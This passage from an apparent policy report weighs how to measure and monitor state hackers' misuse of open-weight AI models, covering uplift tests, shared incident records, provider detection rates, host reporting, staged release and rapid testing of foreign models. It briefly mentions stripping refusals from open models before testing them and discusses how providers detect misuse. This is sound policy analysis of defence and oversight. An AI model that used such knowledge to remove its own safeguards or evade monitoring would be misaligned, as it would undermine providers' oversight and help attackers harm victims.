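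The testers could then run three models on those tasks: the closed model, the new model and the best open model already available. They should first remove the refusals from both open models, since a state would. If the closed and new models each completed 60% of the tasks and the existing open model completed 45%, the release would increase the share of tasks that the best downloadable model can complete by 15 percentage points. An official who saw only the misuse reports might attribute the full 60% to the release.

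Evidence from breached networks could show whether intruders had already run open models and how large those models were. If the known cases all involved small models in stolen cloud accounts, a new model that needs 64 processors would not help those intruders much, though it could still help a state with its own data centre. Chinese military tenders would suggest that the PLA expected to use DeepSeek or Qwen whatever an American developer did, but they would not be evidence about Russia or Iran. An intelligence agency with a source in one hacking unit might learn that the unit had bought enough processors to run the new model.

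Officials would still not know how many of the closed model's state users would switch, or how much more they would achieve if they did. Those users already had a free, unmonitored model that could do three-quarters as much, but they kept using one that a company could monitor. Officials could not tell why from the provider's logs. The users may have needed the extra 15 points, in which case many will leave once they can download an equally capable model. Or they may have found a hosted service convenient and not expected anyone to notice them, in which case they will probably stay.

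With these scores, a ban would be hard to defend because it would hold back only a modest improvement, probably for just a few months until another developer matched it. It would be better to offer the model as a hosted service first, give software companies early access so they can fix the flaws it finds, and publish the weights after the 60 days. If the best existing open model had completed only 10% of the tasks, the case for withholding the weights would be much stronger, and officials could make that case without knowing how many state hackers there were.

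### A shared format for incidents

Companies, security firms and governments describe misuse in different ways, which makes their reports hard to combine. A shared record could include the model and version, whether it was hosted or self-hosted, and how the investigator knew. It could also list separate confidence levels for identifying the model, the people who used it and the state behind them, along with the dates the misuse occurred, was discovered and was published. A common case number would stop people from counting LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL, two names for the same program, as separate programs.

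In the South Korean breaches, the tool's Chinese origin does not show that its user was Chinese or a state employee. DeepSeek's models are available both as a hosted service and as a download, and the breaches are evidence about open weights only if the attacker used a downloaded model.

A reporting format would take little work to create because security companies already exchange technical indicators in a standard format called STIX. Getting people to fill it in would be harder. Victims worry about lawsuits and embarrassment, and agencies may have to leave out the field that explains how they know what they report. An empty field should mean "unknown" and not "no", so that open models don't look safer in the records than they are.

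### Published detection rates

Providers could measure their detection rates with staged operations, as suggested earlier, and publish the results. A provider would need about 80 staged operations to estimate a rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If each cost $20,000, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $1.6 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

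The same exercise would be much harder for self-hosted models. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, testers would need to stage about 750 intrusions in the networks of consenting organisations, at a cost of $15 million. Even then, the result would apply only to those organisations, which probably have better security than most.

Companies could also inflate the figure by choosing testers who are easy to catch, so someone independent should design the tests. To avoid telling hackers too much, a provider could publish a broad range once a year and give the exact figure to the government. The tests need not use any customer's data, although investigators might look at a few innocent accounts while trying to find the testers.

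### Reports from companies that host open models

NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so hosting companies may see much of the use of the most capable open models. These companies could report how many accounts they suspended for suspected state misuse and which models those accounts used, without handing over prompts. Remler wants the Commerce Department to set security-testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers, which could be a start.

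American routing data suggest how much activity such reports might cover. According to Uren, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026. That figure excludes everything people run on their own machines, as would reports from hosts.

Privacy is a serious objection, because many businesses choose open models to keep their data away from other companies. Small hosts also have no investigators, and foreign hosts can ignore an American rule. Strict rules could drive the users of most interest to their own hardware. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* makes a similar point about export restrictions, which it says may leave the government less able to see where models go. Collecting only counts of suspended accounts, and only from large hosts, would avoid most of these problems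 but provide much less detail.

China is trying another way to gather data, by requiring companies to register covered exports, including the recipient and intended use, until its export controls become final. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the information to help decide what to license. Registration suits a contract with a foreign customer, but a company that releases a model for public download has no particular recipient to name.

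### Staged release

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. In the meantime, the developer earns money from the service and can still decide not to publish them.

It will probably not observe much state misuse in that time. With the invented numbers used earlier, providers of closed models would together detect 18 state operations a year, or about one every 20 days. Moonshot allowed 11 days between opening Kimi K3 to users and the planned release of its weights. At that rate, 11 days would produce about half a case, even if investigators recognised every case immediately. States could also wait to use the model until they can download it.

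The time is more useful for testing and fixing software. A research team quoted in NTIA's report thought that studying a model's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Few companies will wait that long when rivals release new models every few weeks. A fixed delay of two or three months for models that pass a hacking threshold might be tolerable. Developers who accepted it would lose customers to those who didn't, unless the US and Chinese governments both asked for it.

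### Faster tests of new foreign models

Remler's proposed 72-hour deadline for assessing new Chinese models is meant to shorten a delay that has been partly administrative, since the Commerce Department had already finished the technical analysis before its first assessments came out. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the House committees also want shared evaluation infrastructure, which would save each agency from building its own.

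Three days is enough to test a model on automated hacking tasks, but not to retrain it as a state might or to have skilled hackers work with it for two weeks. A low score published on the third day could falsely reassure people, and hackers would learn from a high one which model to download. The government could publish a short provisional result, send the details to defenders privately and issue a fuller assessment a month later. It would have to keep expensive processors and experienced testers ready for releases that come without notice, and pay for both even when there is nothing to test.
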